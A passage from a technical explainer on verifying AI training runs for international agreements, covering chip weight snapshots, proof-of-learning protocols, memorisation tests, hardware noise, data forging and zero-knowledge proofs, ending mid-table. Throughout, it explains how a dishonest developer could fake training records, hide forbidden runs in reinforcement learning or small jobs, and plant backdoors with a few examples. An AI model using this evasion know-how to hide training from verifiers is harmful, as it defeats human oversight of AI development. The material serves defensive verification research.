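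Existing chips may offer a partial way around this. NVIDIA's GPUs contain small management processors, at least one of which reportedly has full access to the memory, so new firmware might be able to record snapshots. That would need NVIDIA's help. Petrie and Aarne also suggest a separate device that plugs into the server and reads the GPU's memory directly, which NVIDIA already allows. But a skilled attacker might alter the data as it passes through several components, and NVIDIA's current security mode for confidential work blocks such devices.

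### Why small fine-tuning jobs escape

A run that uses D chip-days leaves f · D snapshots on average, however the prover divides the work among chips. The chance that it leaves none at all is

e^(−f·D)

A large training run is practically certain to leave at least one snapshot, but a small fine-tuning job may leave none. An H100 does about 8.64 × 10^19 operations a day at full speed, so a job of 10^21 operations takes 11.6 H100-days. If each chip takes one snapshot every ten days, the job leaves 1.16 snapshots on average, and there is a 31 percent chance that it leaves none and inspectors would find nothing even if they checked every chip.

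| Operations in the run | H100-days | Expected snapshots | Chance that no chip records one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 1.16 | 0.12 | 89% |
| 10^21 | 11.6 | 1.16 | 31% |
| 2 × 10^21 | 23 | 2.3 | 10% |
| 10^22 | 116 | 11.6 | 0.001% |

The system with 232 inspectors would visit about 2.3 percent of the world's chips each year. On the faster chips that this estimate assumes, a job of 10^21 operations leaves 0.39 snapshots on average, so the inspectors would have less than a 1 percent chance of finding a snapshot from that job within a year.

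Recording snapshots more often helps only a little. Recording one every two and a half days would give the same job a 99 percent chance of leaving at least one on an H100. But the job would still leave only four or five, and inspectors would have to check about half of all chips for a 90 percent chance of finding one. If the chips sent their hashes to a server, the verifier would not have to search for them, but would still need inspections to catch tampered chips.

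Adapter training can go undetected if the snapshot covers only the base weights, because that snapshot looks the same as one taken during ordinary inference.

Shavit deliberately left out small runs, partly because people can carry them out on ordinary consumer chips, and policing these runs would mean watching how people use their own computers. The design still burdens small, legal projects. A verifier who finds an unexplained shard cannot know whether it came from a large or small run, so the prover has to keep transcripts for both.

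### What researchers have built since 2023

Nobody appears to have published a working version of the whole design. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that recording weights on the chip would take one to five years to develop, though they thought it was probably worth trying on existing chips. In April 2026, Ansari rated snapshots combined with checks on training transcripts as technically plausible but lacking a working prototype, and physical inspection as already practical, although it takes a lot of labour.

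The closest working component is a tool from Stoyanov and colleagues that can copy a GPU's memory during training without changing the training program. But the operator runs the tool, so it does not protect a verifier against cheating. At publication, it also could not handle programs that run across several servers, as every large training run does.

Later designs keep the random snapshot but change how the records are stored and protected. Petrie and Aarne would store the hashes in secure hardware and could leave the full records with the prover until they are needed after an incident. They warn that auditing such records by hand could take skilled engineers a long time. Baker and colleagues suggest that each chip also keep a secure count of the records it has made, so that a prover could not delete one unnoticed.

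Policy proposals have to allow for the possibility that none of these checks will be ready in time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, requires owners to switch off their chips when the available checks cannot give enough assurance that the chips are not doing forbidden work. Inspectors or another approved method must then continually confirm that the chips stay off.

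## How is a training record checked against a snapshot?

When inspectors find a snapshot hash on a chip, the prover must hand over the matching shard and the training transcript that explains it. The verifier must then decide whether the transcript is true. Repeating the whole run would take far too much computation. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) points out that a government doing this routinely would need as much computation as all the developers it audits combined. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to test a transcript by repeating only a small part of the training.

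### Proof of learning

Most of these methods build on a scheme from *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021), which was designed mainly for ownership disputes. Whoever trained a model has checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) that a thief who copied only the finished model lacks.

1. The prover trains as usual and saves the weights every k steps. For every step it also records which examples it used, a hash of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate.
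2. The prover encrypts this record so that only the verifier can read it, then signs and publishes it.
3. The verifier checks the starting weights. They must look like random draws from the distribution that the prover declared, or come with a proof of their own if the run continued from an existing model.
4. The verifier measures how far the weights moved between each checkpoint and the next, and picks the Q largest moves in each epoch (one pass through the data).
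5. For each of these segments, the verifier loads the earlier checkpoint and repeats the k steps on the recorded examples.
6. The verifier accepts the record if every re-run ends close enough to the checkpoint that the prover reported:

‖W′_(t+k) − W_(t+k)‖ ≤ ε

W_(t+k) is the reported checkpoint, W′_(t+k) is the verifier's own result, and the bars denote the distance between the two sets of weights. If an epoch has S steps and the verifier re-runs Q segments of k steps each, it repeats a share Qk/S of the training. With 390 steps per epoch, a checkpoint every 39 steps and one re-run segment per epoch, that share is a tenth.

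The tolerance ε allows for the drift that small hardware differences cause even in an honest re-run. Jia and colleagues measured this drift on ResNet-20, a small image classifier. When they repeated a single step, the new weights differed from the originals by about 0.1 percent of the distance between two independently trained models. When they repeated all 200 epochs from the same starting weights and data order, the difference was about 96 percent of that distance. A verifier therefore has to check a run in short segments, because repeating it from start to finish and comparing the final weights isn't reliable.

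The verifier re-runs the largest weight updates because honest updates tend to be small, while a prover who skips work has to make the same total change in fewer, larger updates. A prover can exploit a fixed rule like this, and Shavit notes that later papers found fake records that pass it.

The test of whether the starting weights are random is quite sensitive. ResNet-20 failed it after about seven updates, when the model was barely better than random guessing. But a prover can pick starting weights that pass such a test and still suit its purpose, so Choi and colleagues consider these tests too loose.

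### Shavit's stricter problem

Proof of learning protects against someone who wants to claim a model without paying to train it, so a fake that costs more than honest training does not count as a failure. But a prover hiding a forbidden run did the training itself, knows the true transcript, and might be willing to spend twice the cost of the run to hide it. Shavit calls the problem of verifying records from such a prover "proof of training transcript".

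In his definition, a transcript is T = {M, D, W}. M is everything needed to repeat the run apart from the data, including the settings and random seed. D is the sequence of data batches, and W is the set of intermediate checkpoints. A protocol is a pair (R, V), where R sets out how the prover must train and report, and V is the verifier's procedure. For final weights W_t, the verifier should nearly always accept a true transcript:

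Pr[V(T, W_t) = accept] > 1 − δ₁

where δ₁ is small. A fake transcript T′ = {M′, D′, W′} is one that differs substantially from the true one, so that

d₁(D, D′) ≥ δ₃ and/or d₂(M, M′) ≥ δ₄

Here d₁ counts the data points added or removed, and d₂ measures the difference in settings. Changes smaller than these limits do not count as fakes, so the definition does not protect against a prover who hides only a few examples.

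The protocol is J-efficient if V takes at most J time to run. It is F-hard if no algorithm A that runs in less than F time can turn the true transcript into a fake for which

Pr[V(A(T), W_t) = accept] > 1 − δ₂

The verifier wants J to be a small fraction of the compute used for training and F to be many times that amount. Shavit does not say how large δ₂ should be. If it is small, the condition rules out only fakes that pass almost every time, which is weaker than a regulator would want. Choi and colleagues set a stricter requirement: the verifier must reject, with probability at least 1 − δ₂, any fake that a prover could feasibly compute, with δ₂ far below one half.

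No known protocol provably meets either definition. Choi and colleagues offer practical tests for a slightly narrower problem, proof of training data, in which the verifier must confirm the data but not every setting.

### Faithfulness and uniqueness

Choi and colleagues divide the problem into two conditions. A transcript is faithful if its checkpoints could have come from training on the reported data in the reported way. It is unique if the prover cannot find a different dataset that would lead to the same final weights with honest training.

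Re-running segments tests only faithfulness. A prover could claim that its finished model was the random starting point and that no training took place, which would leave no segments to re-run. It could also start a short, genuine run from weights very close to the finished model and report only that run, and every segment would pass. To rule out such records, the verifier has to restrict how runs may begin and how they use their data, and the prover has to follow those restrictions from the start.

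### Fixing the starting weights and data order

Choi and colleagues take both the starting weights and the order of the data out of the prover's hands by deriving them from the dataset itself. The prover hashes every data point, joins the hashes together and hashes the result to get a seed:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(d_a) ∘ s_rand)

H is the hash function, d₁ to d_a are the data points, ∘ means joining end to end, and s_rand is a 32-bit number that the prover may choose so it can run several experiments on the same data. One public generator turns s into the starting weights, and another turns it into the order of the data. The last few data points in that order are held out of training as a validation set, which the verifier uses for comparison.

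A verifier who has the dataset, or only the hashes of its data points, can recompute the seed and check the starting weights. The check also stops a prover from splitting one long run into several short ones, each with the previous run's final weights passed off as its initialisation.

The fixed order guards against a subtler trick, in which the prover uses the model's current weights to construct a batch of data whose gradient moves them in almost any direction, including towards a model trained on forbidden data. The prover has to choose all the data before it knows the weights at any step, because later changing a single bit of one example would change the whole order and the starting weights.

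The prover could still try many seeds to find one that leads to the weights it wants. Choi and colleagues argue informally that this would not work in practice for ordinary networks. Reordering the units within a hidden layer, along with their connections, gives a network that behaves identically but has different weights, and a layer with b units has b! such arrangements. Training from a random start is equally likely to end near any of them, so the chance of reaching one particular set of weights is tiny. The argument assumes that the arrangements lie far apart, and Choi and colleagues leave open when that is true. The argument fails for models with a single linear layer, where every run on the same data ends with nearly the same weights.

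Shavit suggests adding a step in which the chip's firmware records a hash of the settings and data batches at the start of a run. The snapshot is taken later, at a random moment, so the prover commits to its data before it knows which numbers it will have to explain. The seed ties the data to its order, and the hash shows that both existed before the snapshot. Without the hash, the prover could search for months after the snapshot for a dataset that fits it.

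A developer who collects data during the run can compute a new seed for each large batch of new data. But the scheme does not work for reinforcement learning, because the model produces its own data during training and nobody can hash that data in advance. This is a serious gap, since developers now train most leading models partly by reinforcement learning.

### What a checkpoint remembers

With the order fixed, the verifier still has to check that the prover followed it. Choi and colleagues found a cheap way to do this without repeating any training. A model is temporarily better at predicting text it has just trained on than similar text it has never seen. For a data point d and weights W, they define memorisation as

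M(d, W) = (average loss on the validation set) − (loss on d)

and measure how much it rises from one checkpoint to the next:

Δ(d, i) = M(d, W_i) − M(d, W_(i−1))

If the transcript is true, the largest rise for data from segment i should occur at checkpoint i and fade afterwards. Computing a loss takes only a forward pass, so the verifier can test a small sample of the data at every checkpoint.

To test the order, the verifier finds the median rise for data drawn from the whole run, then counts how many points from segment i exceed it. If the prover used some other order, each point has a 50 percent chance of exceeding the median. In that case, 16 or more of 20 sampled points would exceed it only about 0.6 percent of the time, so such a result is good evidence that the model had just trained on that segment.

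A similar comparison puts an upper limit on how much data the prover could have skipped. It uses the level below which 10 percent of validation points fall. Few points that the model has just trained on should fall below this level, but about 10 percent of skipped points will, because they behave like validation points. If only 2 percent of the segment's points fall below it, the prover skipped at most 20 percent of the segment. A high upper limit does not prove that the prover skipped anything, but it is a reason to re-run the segment.

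The verifier also compares the distance between each pair of neighbouring checkpoints with the distances between nearby pairs, and checks that the validation loss changes smoothly. It adds any segment that looks odd to a list for re-running. Choi and colleagues also add some randomly chosen segments to the list, because a prover who trained on extra data in every segment would make all the distances larger, and none would stand out.

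These tests take about 1.3 percent as much compute as the training. For each segment, the verifier computes losses on four data samples, each 1 percent of the segment's size, and a forward pass takes about a third as much compute as a training step (4 × 0.01 × 1/3 ≈ 0.013). Re-running segments takes additional compute.

### The experiments

Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, on 8.8 billion tokens of web text. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps of the 18,000-step run, which gave 18 segments. They then simulated four ways of faking the transcript.

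| Simulated cheat | What the researchers did | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| Joining two runs | Switched to the checkpoints of a second run after the ninth checkpoint | A jump in the weights, and no memory of data from before the switch |
| Inventing checkpoints | Trained to the fifth checkpoint, then blended in a straight line towards the final one | Missing memorisation, visible with 1 percent of the data |
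| Adding hidden data | Added 50 percent more web text, or 5 percent more data in the form of code, to one segment | A larger weight change, then a failed re-run |
| Skipping data | Left out 5, 50 or 95 percent of the data | A higher estimate of the share skipped |

The memorisation test did not detect the hidden data, because the verifier can test only the data that the prover declares, and the model had trained on all the declared data. For hidden data, the protocol relies on the size of the weight changes and on re-running.

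Choi and colleagues also tested published checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers released the exact order of the training data. The memorisation effect was clearer in larger models. In the 70-million-weight model, it had nearly vanished by the end of training, when the learning rate was low, and the estimate of skipped data was too loose to be useful. In the billion-weight model, it was still clear at the last few checkpoints, even with 0.1 percent of the data.

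That trend is encouraging, since the models regulators care about are much larger. But these are early results. The largest model had a billion weights, all were language models, and the researchers simulated only four kinds of cheat, two from earlier papers and two of their own. They describe the tests as an opening proposal. They also say the protocol would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments, which is enough for a prover to plant a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers).

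### Why the verifier cannot rely on a sample

Suppose a transcript has 1,000 segments and the verifier re-runs 20 randomly chosen ones. If the prover has joined two genuine runs, only the segment at the join is false. The verifier has a 2 percent chance of picking that segment, and would have to re-run 900 segments to have a 90 percent chance.

| False segments out of 1,000 | Chance that 20 re-runs include at least one |
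|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 50 | 65% |
| 100 | 88% |
| 200 | 99% |

Re-running a sample of segments works well for catching a prover who faked a large part of the run, but very poorly for catching a single false join. That one join can hide everything that came before it in the second run, which may include months of training on forbidden data. The verifier therefore needs tests that can cover every segment with little compute, and should use re-runs to follow up on suspicious segments. In this example, re-running 20 segments takes 2 percent of the compute used in the original training, while the tests from Choi and colleagues cover all 1,000 segments with 1.3 percent.

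Experiments broadly support the arithmetic. In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) trained small networks of 100,000 to 500,000 weights and simulated a cheat who faked the last part of some runs. The verifier re-ran ten segments of 50 steps each. If a share s of the segments is false, the chance of missing all of them is at most (1 − s)^10, or 35 percent when s is 10 percent. In the tests, 31 to 49 percent of runs with that share faked passed, depending on the type of network. The 49 percent figure was mostly due to unlucky draws, but one run passed because the tolerance was too loose to reject a partly faked segment that the verifier drew. To catch 95 percent of these runs, the verifier would need to re-run 29 segments.

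Nguyen and colleagues also tried a low-compute test that covers every step, using summary statistics of the gradients that the prover reports. When the prover faked a run by copying statistics from its own genuine training and adding a little noise, the best detector did only slightly better than chance. The memorisation test avoids this weakness because the verifier computes the losses itself from the checkpoints. However, the prover must have committed to those checkpoints before learning which segments the verifier will choose. If the verifier reveals its choices one at a time during the run, the prover can fake everything after the last one.

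### Checking during the run

A newer approach does most of the checking while the model trains. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a program that runs beside the training code and makes a fingerprint of the weights, the optimizer's state and the data at every update. The program adds each fingerprint to a signed chain, so nobody can alter an earlier entry without breaking the later ones. It also replays about 1 percent of the updates, chosen at random, and compares the results.

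The program makes the fingerprints quickly by multiplying each weight matrix by a small set of fixed random directions and hashing the result. A change to a few weights will almost certainly alter the fingerprint. A prover could spread a change over many weights so that it cancels in the chosen directions. Liu and Sharma tried to optimise such changes on a model with 100 million weights, but the fingerprint detected every change that mattered to the model's outputs.

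On a model with two billion weights, the system made training up to 19 percent slower and used up to 11 percent more memory. It detected added, removed and replaced data almost every time when the amount was large enough to poison a model. Liu and Sharma found that the statistical test from Choi and colleagues does not reliably detect added data, which agrees with the original results. Replaying a 1 percent sample of updates will catch at least one of 500 altered updates more than 99 percent of the time, but will catch a single altered update only 1 percent of the time.

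This system is the most practical so far, but it relies on an assumption that is generous for arms control. The checking program runs on the prover's own computers, and it is secure only if the prover can't extract or forge its disguised code. That may be reasonable for a public leaderboard, the use Liu and Sharma built the system for, but a state with skilled hackers is a much stronger opponent. The slowdown is also close to the 20 percent that Shavit expects provers to resist.

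### Keeping the prover's secrets

A transcript contains nearly everything a developer wants to protect, including its data, code and weights. Shavit proposes checking transcripts on a trusted cluster, a group of chips that the prover and verifier both trust and that has no connection to the outside world. A neutral third party could run the cluster, or the prover and verifier could oversee it together. Under this procedure, the verifier never sees the raw transcript.

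1. The prover gives the verifier the snapshot hashes from its chips, along with hashes of the settings, data and checkpoints in each transcript. It may also have to reveal the distances between checkpoints, so that the verifier can choose which segments to test.
2. The verifier inspects a sample of chips to confirm the snapshot hashes, selects segments, and sends the corresponding hashes to the cluster.
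3. The prover loads the actual data, settings and checkpoints into the cluster, which hashes them and confirms that they match.
4. The cluster re-runs the selected segments. To check a snapshot, it starts from a nearby earlier checkpoint, trains up to the moment of the snapshot, and compares the right slice of the weights with the recorded shard. The two must lie within ε of each other.
5. The cluster reports only whether the transcript passed or failed.
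6. If it passed, the verifier can use the same cluster to check whether the run broke any rules.

Scher and Thiergart point out that partial re-running in a mutually trusted datacentre can verify practically every property of a run, because the whole transcript is available to examine. The prover is protected because only a short answer leaves the datacentre. Baker and colleagues describe the general principle as letting a lot of information into the cluster and very little out. A test that returns only "pass" or "fail" can't leak much, even if the prover does not know what the test looks for.

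Verifiers have good reason to keep some tests secret, because a prover considering a fake then has to worry about tests it doesn't know about. The prover has to commit to its transcript before it knows how the verifier will examine it, and Shavit suggests that verifiers could build up private collections of tests, as nuclear inspectors do.

The cluster also needs hardware similar to the prover's, so Shavit suggests one cluster for each type of training chip. The prover must store the checkpoints until the verifier has finished with them, and each may take up terabytes. If a verifier checked every transcript with the 1.3 percent tests and re-ran another 2 percent of segments, a prover with 10,000 chips training constantly would need a trusted cluster of roughly 330 similar chips. If the verifier can't get the right hardware, Choi and colleagues suggest asking the prover to repeat a chosen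 segment on its own chips and save checkpoints closer together. The verifier could then repeat the process on those shorter segments until they are short enough to check.

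## Why can a false training record still pass?

A verifier accepts a segment of a training transcript when its own re-run ends close enough to the checkpoint that the prover reported. A false record can pass because the verifier allows some difference between the two results, and because different data can lead to almost the same weights. The test also assumes that the prover fixed its data in advance and used ordinary training code.

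### Why honest re-runs differ

A computer stores numbers with a fixed number of digits and rounds the result of every addition, so the order of a long sum affects its last digits. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) gives an example in which adding 10.02, 0.2 and a number close to 13.16 in two different orders produced 32-bit results that differed in the last bit. The results still differed after being rounded to 16 bits.

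A GPU splits each sum among thousands of parallel threads, and GPU types differ in how they split it. The software may also time several versions of an operation just before running it and pick the fastest. A model spread over four chips adds up its partial results in a different order than it would on two. Each of these differences changes the result only slightly, but every later training step builds on that result.

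Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured these errors on four networks with 1,601 to 5.7 million weights. They repeated recorded training steps and took the largest distance between the new and original weights as the error. For LeNet, a small image classifier, the error was about 10^-8 on the same GPU in 32-bit arithmetic and about 10^-7 on a different type of GPU. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, the error reached about 10^-5. Model size and batch size made little difference.

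The software's deterministic mode, which fixes the order of operations, eliminated the error when the GPU type stayed the same. Between two GPU types, however, the error was about 10^-6, larger than in the ordinary mode. A verifier who measured the noise only on its own GPUs might therefore set the tolerance at 10^-8 and reject an honest record from another GPU type. If it raises the tolerance to 10^-6, a dishonest prover with the same GPUs as the verifier gets a margin a hundred times larger than the noise requires.

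Lower precision makes this worse. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) split a language model across four GPUs instead of two. This changed 18 times as many output tokens in a 4-bit format as in bfloat16.

### How the allowed error adds up

Let F stand for honest training over one segment, so that an exact re-run from the reported checkpoint W_i gives F(W_i). A record passes every check if, for each segment,

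‖W_(i+1) − F(W_i)‖ ≤ ε

Now compare the reported checkpoints with V_i, the checkpoints of a perfectly honest run from the same starting weights. Suppose that one segment of training multiplies the distance between two sets of weights by at most L. The distance D_i = ‖W_i − V_i‖ then satisfies

D_(i+1) ≤ ε + L · D_i

and after n segments

D_n ≤ ε · (1 + L + L² + … + L^(n−1))

If L = 1, the limit is n · ε. Jia and colleagues measured a single-step error of about 0.1 percent of the distance between two independently trained models. With a tolerance of 0.1 percent, the limit after 1,000 segments equals the whole distance, so a record could pass every check and still end at a different model. If L is only slightly larger, at 1.001, the limit rises to 1.7 times the distance.

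This is a worst case, because it requires all the errors to push the weights in the same direction. Hardware noise should have no preferred direction, and 1,000 independent random errors of the same size would add up to only about 3 percent of the worst-case distance when L = 1. A verifier could therefore check the direction of the errors as well as their size. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) found that including direction improves models of the noise, but concluded that nobody understands the noise well enough to choose a tolerance that rejects as many false steps as possible without rejecting honest ones.

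### Making results match exactly

The alternative is to remove the noise. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh trained in 64-bit arithmetic and rounded the output of each layer to 32 bits, which erases most differences between GPUs. Occasionally, two GPUs get results on either side of a rounding boundary, so one rounds up and the other down. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded in such cases, and the auditor copies its choices. With this log, three types of NVIDIA GPU produced identical weights throughout training.

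The auditor needed the log for only 20 to 25 values per step, but the trainer could not tell in advance which ones, so it had to record many more. For GPT-2, the log took about 20 megabytes per step after compression, compared with 2.78 gigabytes for saving everything proof of learning would need at each step.

The comparison is much simpler when results are exactly reproducible. The trainer and the auditor each hash their checkpoints and combine the hashes in a Merkle tree, a structure whose single top hash changes if any checkpoint changes. If the top hashes differ, they can find the first checkpoint on which they disagree by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about ten comparisons for 1,000 checkpoints. A third party can then settle the dispute by repeating only the training segment that ends at that checkpoint.

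Later work extended exact training to much larger models. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) fixed the order of every sum, including sums across servers, and published a language model along with its data, checkpoints and a hash for each step. Anyone can replay a step of its training on a consumer GPU or an ordinary processor and get the same bits. Rhyner and colleagues instead used the fact that products of 4-bit numbers usually fit into a 32-bit running total without rounding, so the order of the sum doesn't matter. Their software checks whether this is the case and, where it isn't, recomputes the results exactly.

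| Work | Hardware that gave identical results | Largest model | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | Three types of NVIDIA GPU | 117 million weights, fine-tuning only | 20–40% for the trainer, 30–70% for the auditor |
| Donaghy and colleagues | NVIDIA and Apple GPUs, ordinary processors | 1.6 billion weights, a full pre-training run | 5.2 to 6.8 times as long as optimised training |
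| Rhyner and colleagues | AMD and NVIDIA GPUs | 8 billion weights, 200 steps | 12–61% at the larger input sizes tested |

The last result looks the most promising because 4-bit training is fast. Even with the extra work, it was up to 1.24 times as fast as ordinary bfloat16 training. But the test ran for only 200 steps, and a prover who prefers another format would face a larger overhead.

Exact results reduce ε to zero and remove the accumulated error from the bound, but a false segment can still pass if the verifier never re-runs it. Donaghy and colleagues propose covering a whole run by having many volunteers each check a few steps, which works only because they published everything. A company that keeps its weights and data secret would need a trusted cluster large enough to check the whole run.

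### Fake records and substituted data

In 2022, Fang and colleagues, who included the designers of the original proof-of-learning test, showed that fabricated records can pass it with less computation than honest training requires. They argue that no one can yet prove that any such test is secure. A proof would have to show that someone who already has a finished model cannot construct a valid training path to it with less computation than training takes. Training a neural network can end at many different sets of weights, and it is an open question in learning theory whether knowing one of them determines the path that led there.

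In data forging, a related problem, the prover keeps its true checkpoints but replaces some training examples in the record with others that produce nearly the same gradient, so it appears to have used a different dataset. Earlier researchers proved that this is possible for any tolerance above zero if the prover can make the batches large enough, but they did not establish whether the replacements are close enough to pass in practice.

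Suliman and colleagues tested the published methods and compared the resulting errors with the hardware noise. When the methods replaced a whole batch, the error was at least 10,000 times the largest honest error in 32-bit and ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, and about 100 times the largest honest error in bfloat16. A verifier who has measured the noise properly would catch all of these.

Replacing a single example is harder to detect, because one example among a hundred barely affects the average gradient. In bfloat16, the error from such a replacement was sometimes the same size as the noise and sometimes ten times larger. It also varied a lot during training, and the prover has to hide the example every time it appears. So the tests give good reason to think a verifier can detect a wholesale change of dataset, but much less reason to think it can detect a few missing examples. This is a weakness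 because, as Donaghy and colleagues point out, a few examples can be enough to plant a backdoor.

Exact arithmetic would also help against forging. Suliman and colleagues show that, for simple networks, finding a batch with exactly the same gradient means solving a system of linear equations. The system may have infinitely many solutions, but most are not valid data. An image, for example, needs whole-number pixel values between 0 and 255. They conjecture that finding a valid solution is infeasible, but have not proved it. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) analyses forging mathematically for tolerances above zero, but its analysis of batch training assumes a smooth loss function, which many networks do not have.

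Baker and colleagues suggest adding further requirements, so that a false record has to satisfy many tests at once. Besides the random starting weights, random data order and memorisation tests from Choi and colleagues, their list includes these:

| Requirement | How it makes a false record harder to produce |
|---|---|
| Gradients and activations (the values each layer passes to the next) match on a re-run | The prover has to fake far more than the weights |
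| Values that the chip or a network monitor logged securely match the record | The prover cannot choose these values afterwards |
| The run uses a value that the verifier supplies partway through | The prover cannot prepare later results in advance |
| Checkpoints improve at about the rate that scaling laws predict from the computation used | Implausibly fast or slow progress stands out |
| Most gradients are not very similar to each other | Data designed to push the weights in one direction stands out |
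| Changing the data, weights or algorithm has the expected effect | A record that works only with its exact inputs stands out |
| Declared work accounts for the prover's chip time | The prover has little computing left for making a fake |

The last requirement could narrow the problem. If the verifier knows how the prover used its chips, a fake that takes as much computation as the hidden run would show up as unexplained chip time. The verifier would then only need to rule out fakes that take less computation than the hidden run, as in proof of learning. But the argument is partly circular, because the verifier builds its account of chip time from records it has already accepted.

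Baker and colleagues say it is unclear which of these requirements would be sufficient. The requirements make cheating harder, but they are not a proof of security, and someone could still invent an attack that satisfies all of them.

### Data that the model creates

Choi and colleagues rely on a random data order, which is impossible for data that a model writes during reinforcement learning. The problem is milder for training that deliberately moves from easy to hard examples, where the order is part of the method.

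Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could instead check that the prover did not generate the data in a way that helps it cheat. They do not describe a tested method, but the verifier could, for example, repeat some of the generation. Each of the model's attempts at a task depends on the current weights, a prompt and some random numbers. If the record contains all three, the verifier can run the model again and compare the outputs.

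The check could work without any tolerance for numerical differences. According to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), NVIDIA chips can reproduce inference bit for bit at full speed if the prover records the chip type, the exact weights, how it divided the model among chips, the software versions, and the batch size at each forward pass. This doesn't apply to software that uses atomic floating-point additions, in which threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. The verifier could also require the random numbers to depend on a value that it supplies during the run, which would stop the prover from preparing outputs in advance.

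If the verifier repeats the generation, the prover still chooses the prompts and the program that scores the answers, and could choose them to steer the model. The verifier may be unable to repeat attempts that involve a live website or another outside system. Even honest records contain mismatches, because developers often generate the attempts with one program and train with another. Rhyner and colleagues note that the two programs often add numbers in different orders, so they calculate slightly different probabilities for the same text.

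Until researchers test a method of this kind, a verifier can check a leading model's pre-training far better than its later reinforcement learning, so a prover with something to hide would have good reason to hide it in the reinforcement learning.

### Code that is not gradient descent

A re-run confirms that the declared code turns one checkpoint into the next, but not that the code trains the model. Baker and colleagues describe a program that overwrites the weights with values prepared earlier and hidden in the supposed training data. Such a program would give the same result on every re-run, so exact arithmetic would not expose it.

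Their main defence is to require the code to have the structure of gradient descent. The prover has to supply separate functions for the forward pass and loss, the backward pass and the update, and together these have to compute

g_i = ∇L(f(W_i, X_i))

W_(i+1) = W_i + u(g_1, …, g_i)

Here X_i is the batch of data, f the forward pass, L the loss, g_i the gradient and u the update rule. The update can depend on past gradients, as in common optimizers, but it cannot read the data directly. Baker and colleagues also suggest keeping u simple, for instance by limiting it to 10,000 characters of Python code. The verifier runs each function in isolation so that the function can read only its permitted inputs. To check the gradients, the verifier uses its own backward pass instead of the prover's.

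A dishonest prover could then hide something only in the forward pass and the loss, so the verifier could concentrate its inspection there, perhaps with help from an AI model that reads code. This is easier than finding every possible backdoor, because the verifier only has to know how the code behaves on the declared data. A developer might have to submit two versions of its code, one written to be easy to inspect and a faster one that it actually used, and the verifier would check that their outputs agree.

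The code can also overstate how much computation a run used. A prover could declare calculations that have no effect on the result, skip them, and use the chip time for something else. This would undermine compute accounting, though it would not make the finished model's record false. Baker and colleagues consider it harder to detect than the other ways of inflating a run, such as declaring the same job twice.

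### Recomputing blocks in a protected environment

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor whose contents the operator's other software cannot read or change. If a whole training run happened inside one, the verifier would have much less to check afterwards. But large models do not fit, and *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that even a small image model took about 31 times as long to train this way.

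AFTUNE trains on ordinary GPUs and uses the protected environment only for checking. It divides a fine-tuning run into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model over a few training steps. During training, it hashes the values that cross the borders of each block: activations, gradients, weights and the optimizer's averages. Later, the customer picks some blocks, and the protected environment on an ordinary processor recomputes them from the saved border values. Because neighbouring blocks share a border, the whole run is correct if every block is correct.

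This lets a verifier check a small piece of a secret model without holding the weights. But because it checks only a sample, it can miss isolated changes. The customer can improve the odds of finding them by choosing blocks to suit the suspected cheat, such as checking the first layers at every step to see whether the provider used the right data.

AFTUNE also compares results within a tolerance, so hardware noise is still a problem. The error from this noise grows with the size of the block. When Jin and colleagues used the same method to check inference in bfloat16, the error in honest runs was large enough for an attacker to exploit. Errors in 32-bit arithmetic were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller.

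Storage is another limit. For a model with 14 billion weights, the saved values took up at least 179 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples. At that rate, a million examples would need about 87 terabytes, which may be acceptable for fine-tuning but not for a long pre-training run.

AFTUNE protects a customer who supplies the data and settings and knows the hash of the starting model. A prover hiding a forbidden run would supply all of these itself. The verifier would then know that the record is consistent, but not whether the starting model had already undergone forbidden training.

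### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method that lets a prover show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. For training, the statement could be that certain hidden data and weights produce the next checkpoint. The verifier does not have to repeat the computation or trust the prover's chips.

The difficulty is that the proof takes so long to produce. Srivastava and colleagues cite an earlier system that needed 22 minutes to prove a single training step for an image model with 10 million weights. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) put the figure at about 15 minutes in *zkLLMPoT*. At that rate, a 100,000-step run would take almost three years to prove. Existing systems also convert the model to whole-number arithmetic, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one the GPU performed.

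Liang and colleagues avoid most of the computation needed to prove training by proving the model's test score instead. The trainer commits to its finished weights, the auditor then chooses test data, and the trainer proves how well the model scores on it. This is useful for verifying a safety test, but it is no evidence of how the trainer produced the weights.

In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose a way to prove the training itself:

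1. Before training, the trainer publishes hashes of its dataset, its starting weights, and a description of the model and training step.
2. During training, the chips hash selected intermediate results at every step. A device that the auditor has installed on the network hashes the traffic between servers.
3. The auditor picks a step and some random entries from its results. The trainer repeats the step and gives the values to a proof program.
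4. The program proves that the values match the published hashes and that the original 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic is correct, without revealing the values.

If 1 percent of the entries in a result are wrong, checking 4,605 random entries has only about a 10^-20 chance of missing the error. Each proof could also include a running count of operations and show that the total stays under a limit, which would suit a rule that limits training computation. But this certainty applies only to the steps the auditor picks.

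| Method | What it proves | Largest model | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
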